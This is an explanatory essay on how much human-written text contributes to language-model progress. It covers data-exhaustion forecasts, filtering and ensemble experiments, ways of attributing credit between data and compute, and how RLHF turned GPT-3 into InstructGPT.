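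The estimate of demand starts from the largest datasets of 2024, at roughly 10 trillion tokens, and averages two projections. One continues the historical trend, and the other follows the expected growth in compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. Demand reaches the stock of text in 2028 in the median projection, and between 2026 and 2032 in most of the others. If frontier developers overtrain by a factor of five, this happens about a year earlier.

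Figures published since then roughly agree with the median. Qwen3, released in April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in early 2028. Under the forecast, the training run that exhausts the stock would use about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations, 100 times as many as Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year, runs would reach that size just under three years after Grok 4.

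More recent work gives a similar date. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Bengio and colleagues list a shortage of data among the things that could slow progress before 2030.

Demand for text grows so quickly that a tenfold error in the estimated size of the usable web would move the date by only two or three years. A larger risk to the forecast is its assumption that demand will keep growing at the same rate. As the Llama 3 calculation suggests, many models already have more text than they can use well, and only much larger models would make hundreds of trillions of tokens worthwhile.

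The forecast also covers only public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook, together with messaging apps, could raise the total stock to about 3 quadrillion tokens. That would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and no single company could lawfully obtain most of the private text. Users wrote it without expecting anyone to train on it, and competing companies each hold part of it.

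Paying people to write more is hardly practical at this scale. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, which is comparable to the amount of text already in Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages behind most open datasets. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Paid human work can add to the coverage of training data, but it cannot match the quantity of text from decades of unpaid writing. The team expects developers to overcome the shortage in other ways, such as training models on text that models generate or getting them to learn more from the same text.

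### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to learn more from a fixed collection of text is to make several full passes through it, called epochs. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much extra epochs help, and Villalobos and colleagues used their results for the repetition adjustment. Repeating text, or mixing in more computer code, could make up for losing up to 75% of the text. Further repetition helped less and less, and the total benefit equaled that of having between 3 and 15 times as much text.

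Muennighoff and colleagues' equation implies that another epoch always helps at least slightly, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that it can do harm. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. Repeating the text at first lowered the loss of a model with 300 million parameters, but after too many epochs its loss on unseen text started to rise. The model was overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of its training text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. Making the model larger didn't solve this, and a version with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen such cases too, but removed most of them before fitting their equation.

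Kim and colleagues then adjusted weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. They found that the best setting for their largest models was about 30 times stronger than usual. With this change, larger models were again reliably better than smaller ones.

They also trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and ordering of the text, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three such models, each with 300 million parameters, beat the best result the team projected for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model picks up different patterns from the same text.

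They measured the gain by calculating how much text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. That method already included repetition at its best setting.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, best single model trained | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay, projected to unlimited size | 2.29 times |
| Five combined models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 times |
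| Ensembles, projected to unlimited size and number | 5.17 times |

The 3.75 is the more reliable of the ensemble figures because the team trained those models. The 5.17 relies on extrapolating one fitted curve to infinitely many models and then another to infinitely large ones.

The method needs less text but more compute. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a model trained on 200 million tokens should have 10 million parameters. The ensemble of five had 7 billion in total, 700 times as many, and each member read the text many times over. An ensemble also takes more compute to use, since every member has to run for each word. The team could avoid most of that extra compute through distillation. A single model of 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

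In a more practical trial, the researchers continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. Standard training on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%, so the team reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of this gain came from using smaller batches and repeating the text, and the team didn't tune the 73-billion-token run similarly. The comparison therefore probably overstates the ensemble's advantage, but it suggests that ordinary training leaves much of the information in a specialised dataset unused.

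No one knows whether any of this carries over to frontier models. The pretraining experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, and the roughly fivefold gain held at all four sizes tested. Qwen3's dataset is more than 20,000 times larger than that. If a fivefold gain held at that scale, it would be like having five times as much human text, but demand growing 2.4-fold a year would use that up in less than two years. To replace a growing supply of text for longer, data efficiency would have to keep improving about as fast as demand grows.

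## How much came from choosing better text?

A model can learn much more from one collection of text than from another of the same size. Anson Ho suspects that better data accounts for most software progress, partly because of an argument the AI researcher Beren Millidge made in 2025. Millidge thinks that much of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" comes from data, and that they should count data as a third input alongside compute and algorithms.

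In his experience, very few recent algorithmic changes have had a massive effect. The main exceptions are reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and midtraining, which both depend on suitable datasets. He points out that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up. He credits almost all of the difference to Qwen3's data, which contains a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions resembling the tests developers care about. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

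Millidge acknowledges that he has no detailed measurements. His Qwen3 example doesn't isolate the effect of better text selection, because Qwen3 was also trained on 18 times as much text as Llama 2. He also counts synthetic text and paid expert work as "data", along with better selection. To find where the gains come from, he proposed training architectures from 2022 and 2025 on datasets from both years, with the same compute.

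### Old and new recipes on old and new text

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and his co-author Han published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public collection of text, or corpus. They then trained models using combinations of recipe and corpus.

The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and differ, for example, in their optimiser, normalisation and encoding of word positions. The oldest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest is UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered a far larger web crawl with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

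Since prediction error is a poor guide when the corpora differ, Patel and Han used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They obtained each compute multiplier as follows:

1. At five budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ operations, they looked for the best balance between parameters and tokens for each pairing of recipe and corpus.
2. They trained several copies of each model from different random starting points and plotted the average OLMES score against compute.
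3. They took the score that the older recipe or corpus reached at a given budget, and found the smallest budget at which the newer one reached the same score. The ratio of the two budgets is the multiplier.

At $10^{19}$ operations, the multiplier was 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model recipes. That works out to yearly gains of 1.51-fold for data and 1.24-fold for recipes.

The team also trained all 49 combinations at a single budget of about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The sum of one effect for the recipe and another for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores, so they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. Each score comes from a single training run.

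At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest compute budget is enough to train a model of roughly 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more tokens than that, so the 12-fold gain comes mostly from which pages the models read rather than from how much text was available.

The gain was also measured on only one set of tests. The Pile, a corpus that mixes web text with patents, medical papers, computer code and parliamentary debates, did much worse than the cruder OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because such material hardly helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test would probably have ranked the corpora differently. Patel and Han had to extrapolate to get multipliers for the Pile and the GPT-NeoX recipe, so those two figures are even less reliable.

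The experiment may also understate the benefit of the recipes. The team mainly tuned the learning rate, and all the models shared one tokeniser, so the comparison excluded any progress in tokenisers. The experiment didn't cover post-training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest budget in the experiment.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become impractically slow. Better normalisation and initialisation, mixture-of-experts designs and faster ways of computing attention (the step in which a Transformer relates words to one another) all removed such obstacles. Hardly any of these obstacles arise at $10^{19}$ operations, so the experiment captures almost none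 of the benefit of removing them.

### How filtering works

Most of the corpora in the experiment are subsets of Common Crawl, so their differences come largely from extraction and filtering. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) had already studied these steps in *DataComp-LM*. They assembled 240 trillion tokens from every Common Crawl archive before 2023, fixed the training recipe and varied only the data.

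Even the method of converting web pages into plain text made a difference. Replacing Common Crawl's own text files with the output of a better extraction program raised a model's score on 22 core tasks from 20.7 to 24.1. The team then removed spam, non-English pages and duplicates, and ranked the remaining documents with a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of words. They trained the classifier on about 200,000 examples of good text and as many ordinary web pages, and kept the 10% of documents it scored highest.

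The choice of good examples mattered a lot. The best set combined answers to written instructions with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. It gave a core score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia articles were the examples. People's direct judgements of quality were of limited use for picking training text. But people also wrote the Reddit posts, and a small number of those posts helped select text from a pool of trillions of tokens.

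The resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion of its tokens scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for a model of the same size trained on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational text.

Li and colleagues also report that their best model scored 64% on MMLU, close to Llama 3 8B's 66%, while using 6.6 times less compute. That comparison overstates the benefit of the data, because Llama 3 8B was so heavily overtrained that much of its extra compute improved it very little. Li and colleagues also included code and mathematics from other collections in their final run.

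According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), quality filters help mainly by removing bad text at scale, and small collections of excellent text are too uniform to train on alone and more useful as examples for a filter. Consistent with this, *DataComp-LM* found that mixing in Wikipedia, books and scientific papers improved models trained on weaker web corpora but lowered the core score of a model trained on the stronger DCLM-Baseline from 31.1 to 29.5.

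### Larger training runs

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study done partly at Apple, measured how much selecting text helps at up to $10^{22}$ operations, a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget. The researchers trained over 500 models. They ranked web pages by their similarity to questions from the tests the model should do well on, using only questions set aside for training, and kept the top 10% of the text.

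On ten standard tests, training on this selection took 4.7 times less compute than training on the unselected pool, and 1.8 to 2.8 times less than training on text chosen by the best existing filters. The pool had already been coarsely cleaned, so the saving relative to raw web pages could be larger. The saving varied widely between tests, from 10.4-fold on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to 1.8-fold on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is found in particular documents.

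They also checked what the models lost, using 39 other tests. These are the scores of models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

| Basis for choosing the text | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ten standard tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| The DCLM-Baseline classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Choosing text to suit the standard tests raised scores on those tests and lowered scores on others. This is good evidence for Millidge's suspicion that some of the apparent progress comes from preparing models for the tests. But the losses were small, and choosing text similar to a varied set of tests produced a good all-round model.

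As budgets grew, the best filter became less strict. It kept about 3% of the text at $10^{20}$ operations, 10% at $10^{22}$ and 30% at $10^{23}$. The researchers fitted the percentage worth keeping, $F$, to compute $C$:

$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

If the curve holds, it reaches 100% at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, less than the largest known training runs have used. The researchers warn that it may bend before that point. The shift towards loose filters was also much slower when they kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer, which is closer to what companies do.

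Strict filters also leave too little text for training at this scale. The top 10% of one cleaned web corpus in the study came to 630 billion tokens. Removing near-duplicates shrinks DCLM-Baseline to about 1 trillion tokens, so a developer training on 36 trillion, as Alibaba did, would have to go through it about 36 times. A model that needs tens of trillions of tokens therefore can't get the gain that a small model gets from a very strict filter.

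For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on the sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text until more training stopped helping. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest loss, even on educational text.

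They then deliberately added documents with the words in random order. These harmed small models, but a model with 330 million parameters did better with most of the amounts they tried than with none, probably because a scrambled page about Paris still shows which words occur together. Well-written but false text should do more harm, because a model can't easily distinguish it from good text. In a brief check of Common Crawl pages on several academic subjects, far more supported the right answer to a test question than contradicted it.

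Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to estimate that training on the whole 240-trillion-token pool would beat training on a moderately filtered version at around $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs so far, so filtering should remain useful for some years. It saves compute while text is plentiful, but loses value as compute grows relative to text. The 12-fold multiplier is probably too high for frontier models, although nobody has measured the right figure.

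### The case for architecture

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a 3,360-fold gain, which excludes better text. The 22,000-fold estimate is only 6.5 times as large, so data seems to have contributed little. In an earlier version of the paper the gap was about threefold, and some readers concluded that data had contributed at most that much in eleven years. A co-author replied that they had not claimed this.

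The two studies measured quite different things:

| | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012 to 2023 | 2019 to 2025 |
| Starting point | LSTM | GPT-2, a Transformer |
| Measure | Prediction error | Test scores |
| Compute | Extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | Up to $10^{19}$ |

Most of the 3,360 drops out once the starting point is a Transformer. Patel and Han also looked for the best balance between parameters and text for every recipe, old or new, so their estimate leaves out the gain from the Chinchilla rule. Excluding that gain too leaves a factor of 2.6, fairly close to their 3.7 for model recipes, so the studies roughly agree on the value of model changes since GPT-2.

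Estimates of the value of better text differ. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a factor of up to 3, based on the spread among older web datasets in *DataComp-LM*. The paper also mentions a claimed tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline and notes, citing Patel and Han, that newer datasets such as UltraFineWeb may have a larger effect.

Hans Gundlach, its lead author, has since made a lower estimate, guessing that better text quality alone accounts for a factor of 2 to 4. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, used FineWeb-Edu to match GPT-2's accuracy on one test of common sense with roughly 3 to 10 times fewer tokens. But OpenAI had probably repeated GPT-2's training text many times, which wastes compute regardless of the text's quality. Gundlach's figure and the 12-fold one both come from small models and depend heavily on the choice of tests.

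Since 2012, the Transformer has probably contributed more than better text, but among small Transformers since 2019, better text has probably contributed more than better recipes. Millidge's claim is about recent years, so the objection doesn't refute it, at least for pretraining.

### Who could do the selecting

Hardly any of the gains in these experiments required people to write more for AI developers. Researchers got them by extracting and choosing text that already existed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that much of this work looks like something automated researchers could do, since they could propose a corpus, train a model on it and check the score.

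*DataComp-LM* shows how little compute it can take to test a method of curating text. Its smallest experiment takes 26 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, compared with 3,700 hours for a standard run with 7 billion parameters. Across ten curation methods, scores at the small scale had a correlation of 0.885 with scores at the large scale. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, 2025) released models of 14 sizes trained on 25 corpora so that others could study how well small experiments predict the best data.

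Automation could save a lot of human labour. At Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, five researchers spent months building and mixing a training collection of images and text, using more than 200,000 chip-hours. The company later asked an AI agent to find a good mixture of the same material. It notes that most automated research so far has agents change code, and that surprisingly little of it deals with data.

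Small experiments can also mislead an automated researcher. A filter that keeps 3% of the text would look best in them, but a large model needs a much looser one. Someone also has to decide what the scores should measure, and the choice of tests changes which text looks good.

Automated researchers might find the remaining gains from curation in months instead of years, but they would still be working with a finite amount of human-written text. Once a developer has extracted the usable text and found the best mixture for its budget, a better filter can only rearrange what people have already written.

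## Why is the contribution of data so hard to isolate?

Even with perfect records of every training run, researchers would have to choose a rule for dividing the credit between compute and text, because neither is useful without the other. Suppose a model's ability equals the smaller of the developer's compute and its text, where one unit of compute can process one unit of text. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. A developer with 100 units of each gets an ability of 100. Removing either input eliminates 100% of that ability, so the two effects add up to 200%.

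Inputs can also be substitutes, which do the same job. If ability equals the sum of the two inputs, the removal effects add up to 100%. If it equals the larger of the two, the inputs are like two textbooks for the same course, and a student who loses one can learn just as much from the other.

| Ability equals | Compute and text | Lost without compute | Lost without text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
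| The smaller input | 100 and 100 | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| The sum of both | 60 and 40 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| The larger input | 100 and 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Measuring the gain from adding inputs, instead of the loss from removing them, doesn't isolate the contribution of data either. Suppose text and compute are perfect complements, and a developer goes from 10 units of each to 100. If the compute is added first, output doesn't rise until the text is added, so the text gets credit for the whole gain of 90, while the reverse order gives all the credit to compute. A Shapley decomposition averages over the two orders and gives each input half, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't correspond to anything observable.

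Language models fall somewhere in between. By the refitted scaling law, even an infinitely large version of Chinchilla would still have the 0.075 of error that comes from too little text, so making a model larger can compensate for missing text only up to a point. That point moves as methods improve. With the stronger weight decay and ensembles that Kim and colleagues tried, extra compute had the same effect as up to five times as much text. The better algorithm changed how much the same text could improve a model, and no rule for dividing credit handles that neatly.

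Published estimates also contain shares above 100%, but there the reason is that another factor's contribution is negative. Mertens and colleagues broke down the rise in MMLU-Pro scores from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5. Measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, the rise was 2.5. Scaling contributed 2.9, or 116% of the total. Progress common to all developers added 0.7 and the companies' own methods added 0.3, while the effect specific to the two models subtracted 1.3.

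### The order of counting

The experiment that paired model recipes and text corpora from 2019 to 2025 is a real case where the order matters. The newer corpus cut the compute requirement by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiplied, adopting both would cut it by a factor of 44. But a direct comparison of the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus with the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus showed a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, which is $1.57^6$, or about 15-fold, over six years.

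On a logarithmic scale, data's share of that 15-fold gain is:

$$\text{added first: } \frac{\ln 12}{\ln 15} \approx 92\% \qquad\qquad \text{added last: } \frac{\ln (15/3.7)}{\ln 15} \approx 52\%$$

The Shapley share is the average of the two, 72%. The team didn't calculate these percentages; they are arithmetic based on its multipliers.

The calculation assumes that the team compared corpora using the 2019 recipe and compared recipes using the 2019 corpus, but the team specifies the baseline clearly only for the joint figure. If it used the 2025 recipe and corpus for these comparisons instead, the 92% and 52% would swap and the average would still be 72%. It can't have used a 2019 version for one comparison and a 2025 version for the other, because the joint gain would then be 44, apart from measurement error.

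The joint figure is uncertain. A range of one standard deviation around it runs from 1.49-fold to 1.65-fold a year, or about 11-fold to 20-fold over the period. If the separate gains are held fixed, data's Shapley share changes only from 75% at the low end to 70% at the high end, but at the low end data would get 104% of the credit if it were added first. Even a 20-fold joint gain is less than half the 44-fold gain found by multiplying the separate gains, so the benefits of the better recipe and the better corpus seem to partly overlap.

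This can be true even if the gains are mostly independent, as the team concluded. It based that conclusion on a simple sum of recipe and corpus effects, which explained 88% of the variation in scores. Suppose a better corpus raises a score by 8 points, a better recipe raises it by 4, and the two together raise it by 9 instead of 12. A quarter of the expected gain is missing, yet a simple sum of the two effects still explains 96% of the variation among the four scores. The 88% also describes test scores at one budget, and adding points on a test is not the same as multiplying savings in compute.

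The team's headline comparison, that data contributed 3.24 times as much as recipes, comes from dividing 12.0 by 3.7. Dividing the logarithms of those two numbers gives a ratio of 1.9.

### Inputs that grew together

Most estimates come from records of existing models rather than from experiments, and in those records compute, text and methods improved together. If every developer quadrupled its compute, doubled its text and adopted one new method each year, any division of the credit among the three would fit the records equally well. The records also lack the comparisons needed to separate these contributions. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-4 scaled up tenfold with the techniques of its time, which nobody has observed.

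Real developers don't move in step, which creates a different problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out how this distorts the equation behind *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. He takes a simplified version that has only the data term, and adds a term for the differences between laboratories:

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\,\varepsilon$$

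As before, $L$ is the error, $D$ the amount of text and $Y$ the date. The rate of software progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$. The new term, $\varepsilon$, is how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the trend. Nobody can observe $\varepsilon$, so researchers fit the equation without it, and the result is wrong whenever $\varepsilon$ is related to $D$.

If the laboratories with the best methods also collect the most text, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the text, so it overestimates $\beta$ and underestimates software progress. The opposite can happen if good methods let a developer stop collecting text. Whitfill imagines Anthropic having such good algorithms that it beats xAI with a modest dataset and has no reason to enlarge it. Large datasets would then go with weaker methods, so the fit would underestimate the benefit of text and attribute the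 difference to the passing of time.

Whitfill has some evidence for that second case. Controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed, put $\beta$ at about 0.37, but the time-trend study found about 0.04. Doubling the text removes 23% of the error in the data term if $\beta$ is 0.37, but 3% if it is 0.04. If selection explains the whole gap, the study overstated software progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho's team had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset.

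Whitfill also ran simulations using the study's real dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The standard approach gave an estimate of only 16.5% a year when the correlation between the amount of text and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

Those differences seem to be large. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers get the same performance with up to 61 times less compute than others. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times more effectively than those at the 10th. Of the developers they single out, Microsoft has the highest efficiency factor, at 60.5 relative to small developers. Its models include the Phi series, which Ho's review cites as an example of what synthetic data can do, so part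 of Microsoft's advantage may well come from data.

In their *Rosetta Stone* study, Ho and colleagues measured the effect of compute only among models built with the same recipe, which is a sensible remedy. But their central estimate of yearly progress still rose from 6-fold to 9-fold when they followed the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones.

### Missing records and unsuitable tests

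A statistical study can only measure the contribution of inputs that someone recorded. Mertens and colleagues found dataset sizes for 291 models, and for most of the others they used the token count of the base model each was built on. For 16 models, including important proprietary ones, they relied on an outside website's estimates. A token count also doesn't show what the text contained, and the compute total usually omits the compute a developer used for a teacher model.

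*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts the test performance of open models from their size, token count, design choices and training data composition. Including the last two improved the predictions by 3% to 28% over using scale alone. The analysis also suggests that 15% to 25% computer code in the training data is a good compromise between language and programming tasks. But these are associations. A developer that settled on 20% code may also have had better engineers, in which case some of the apparent benefit of the code would come from their work.

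The progress that remains after subtracting everything measurable can't all be attributed to data, because it also reflects measurement error and every cause that nobody thought to include.

The choice of test can also affect how much credit data gets, since developers select training text that resembles the tests. A measure that doesn't depend on exam questions might avoid this problem. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the average prediction error of the company's models on text kept out of training. The error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

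Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity captures only pretraining, and that scores vary with the tokeniser and dataset. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 is barely better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, so the measure misses nearly all the progress from post-training in between. It also doesn't entirely solve the problem of resemblance, since a model trained on text similar to the held-out text will score well, just as one trained on exam-style questions does well on exams.

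### Tracing abilities to particular text

Data-attribution methods start from one trained model and estimate which parts of its training text affected its behavior. The most direct method is to retrain the model without some of the text and compare the results, which takes a full training run for each piece of text tested.

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They calculate how the error on a test example $t$ would change if a training document $z$ counted slightly more:

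$$I(z, t) = -\nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The gradients $\nabla L(t)$ and $\nabla L(z)$ describe how the errors on the test example and the document respond to small changes in the model's parameters. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training error, which determines how far the parameters would move if the document were given more weight. A negative result means that the extra weight would reduce the error on the test example. For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

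Such methods can help find the documents behind a particular answer, or a source that does more harm than good. But the effects they measure for individual sources can't be added up to get the contribution of all the data. If a thousand pages name the capital of France, removing any one changes nothing, but removing all of them may leave the model without the fact. If a proof needs lemmas from two papers, removing either paper loses the whole proof. The effect of data also depends on the test used to measure it. Adding computer code to ordinary pretraining text can improve programming twelvefold while improving reasoning in English by only about 8%.

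*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports a large-scale test of training language models without unlicensed text. The researchers collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, books, code and transcripts. They used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both were competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar compute budgets.

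This suggests that a developer can replace most unlicensed web text with a modest loss in performance, at least at that size. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing that text. The team worked about two years after Meta and could use better methods, which may hide some of the loss. People also wrote most of the replacement text, so the result is weak evidence about the value of human writing as a whole.

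Researchers could in principle calculate a Shapley share for each of the 30 sources, but they would have to train a model on every possible combination of sources, which would take about a billion training runs. Those shares would also divide up only the performance of one model trained with a fixed recipe. To measure how much of the progress came from data, researchers would still need to know how that recipe would have performed with an earlier year's text, and how an earlier recipe would have performed with the new text.

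### Experiments that would separate the inputs

Whitfill recommends assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding an event that changed a developer's compute without affecting its methods. A late delivery of chips might qualify. The equivalent for corpora and recipes is a factorial experiment, in which researchers train models with every combination of old and new corpora and recipes at several scales.

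Existing experiments cover parts of this. *Open-Sci-Ref 0.01*, from LAION, which releases open models and datasets, compares eight corpora at four model sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, but uses only one architecture. The experiment with recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025 varied both, but ran each combination only once and at a single training budget.

A useful next step would be to pair an old and a new recipe with an old and a new corpus, and train each of the four combinations three times at each of $10^{19}$, $10^{20}$, $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ operations. These 48 runs would take about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, roughly 40% of what GPT-3 needed, plus the compute to tune each recipe properly. They would show whether data's advantage shrinks with scale, and whether the gains from better recipes and better text continue to overlap. Researchers should also choose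 some of the tests after fixing the corpora, so that nobody can select text to suit those tests.

At the top of that range, the older corpus, OpenWebText, would be too small for a single pass. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{22}$ operations uses about 180 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has only 9 billion, so the model would have to train on it about 20 times over. The comparison would then reflect both the quality and the size of the newer corpus. Adding a version of the newer corpus cut down to 9 billion tokens would separate the two effects.

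None of this separates the effect of new human writing from that of using old writing better. To do so, researchers could train models only on text written before a certain date, say 2015, 2019 or 2023, keeping the recipe and the number of tokens the same. They could apply both an old and a new filter to each collection, which would give four results for any pair of dates. If, with the new filter, models trained on the 2015 text did as well as those trained on the 2023 text, eight more years of human writing would have added little beyond volume.

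Researchers comparing models trained on older and newer text would have to date each page by when it was written, since a crawl from 2023 includes many pages from 2008. They would also need to remove machine-written text and copies of the test questions from the later collections, and avoid questions about recent events, which the older text can't answer. This experiment would still cover only pretraining, so they would need a separate one for the answers, judgements and tasks that companies pay people to produce.

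## What are human labels and preferences worth?

Demonstrations and preference labels make up a tiny share of the tokens used to train a language model, yet they greatly affected how useful the models became. Developers mostly use them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

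For a pretrained model, the most likely continuation of a request isn't always an answer. When asked in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

### From rankings to a reward

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. The training had three steps:

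1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had generated. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model supplied the scores for reinforcement learning.

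Ranking $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, although comparisons from the same prompt overlap a lot.

The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score, $r(x,y)$. The difference between two scores sets the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer:

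$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the predicted probability is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Training minimises the average of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the one they ranked lower. In the example, this error is 0.31 if the contractor did prefer the first answer and 1.31 if not, so wrong predictions change the scores more.

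In the third step, the model learns to maximise the reward minus a penalty:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave after the first step, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from giving odd answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The researchers also mixed some pretraining text into this step.

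A reward model is most reliable on answers like those that people ranked. As training changes the language model's answers, the old rankings become less relevant, and the developer can collect new rankings of the current answers. Preference labels therefore lose value as models improve, much as RL tasks do.

Labels from some people can be used to predict the preferences of others. Contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' labels predicted the other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time.

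### Did labels replace a hundredfold of scale?

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The comparison covered only prompts from OpenAI's customers. About 57% of these prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where doing what the customer asked matters a lot. The result therefore doesn't establish a general compute multiplier of more than 100.

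RLHF at first lowered the model's scores, however, on several public tests of specific abilities, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the training recovered much of the loss, but InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. On those tests, the compute multiplier for human labels would be below 1.

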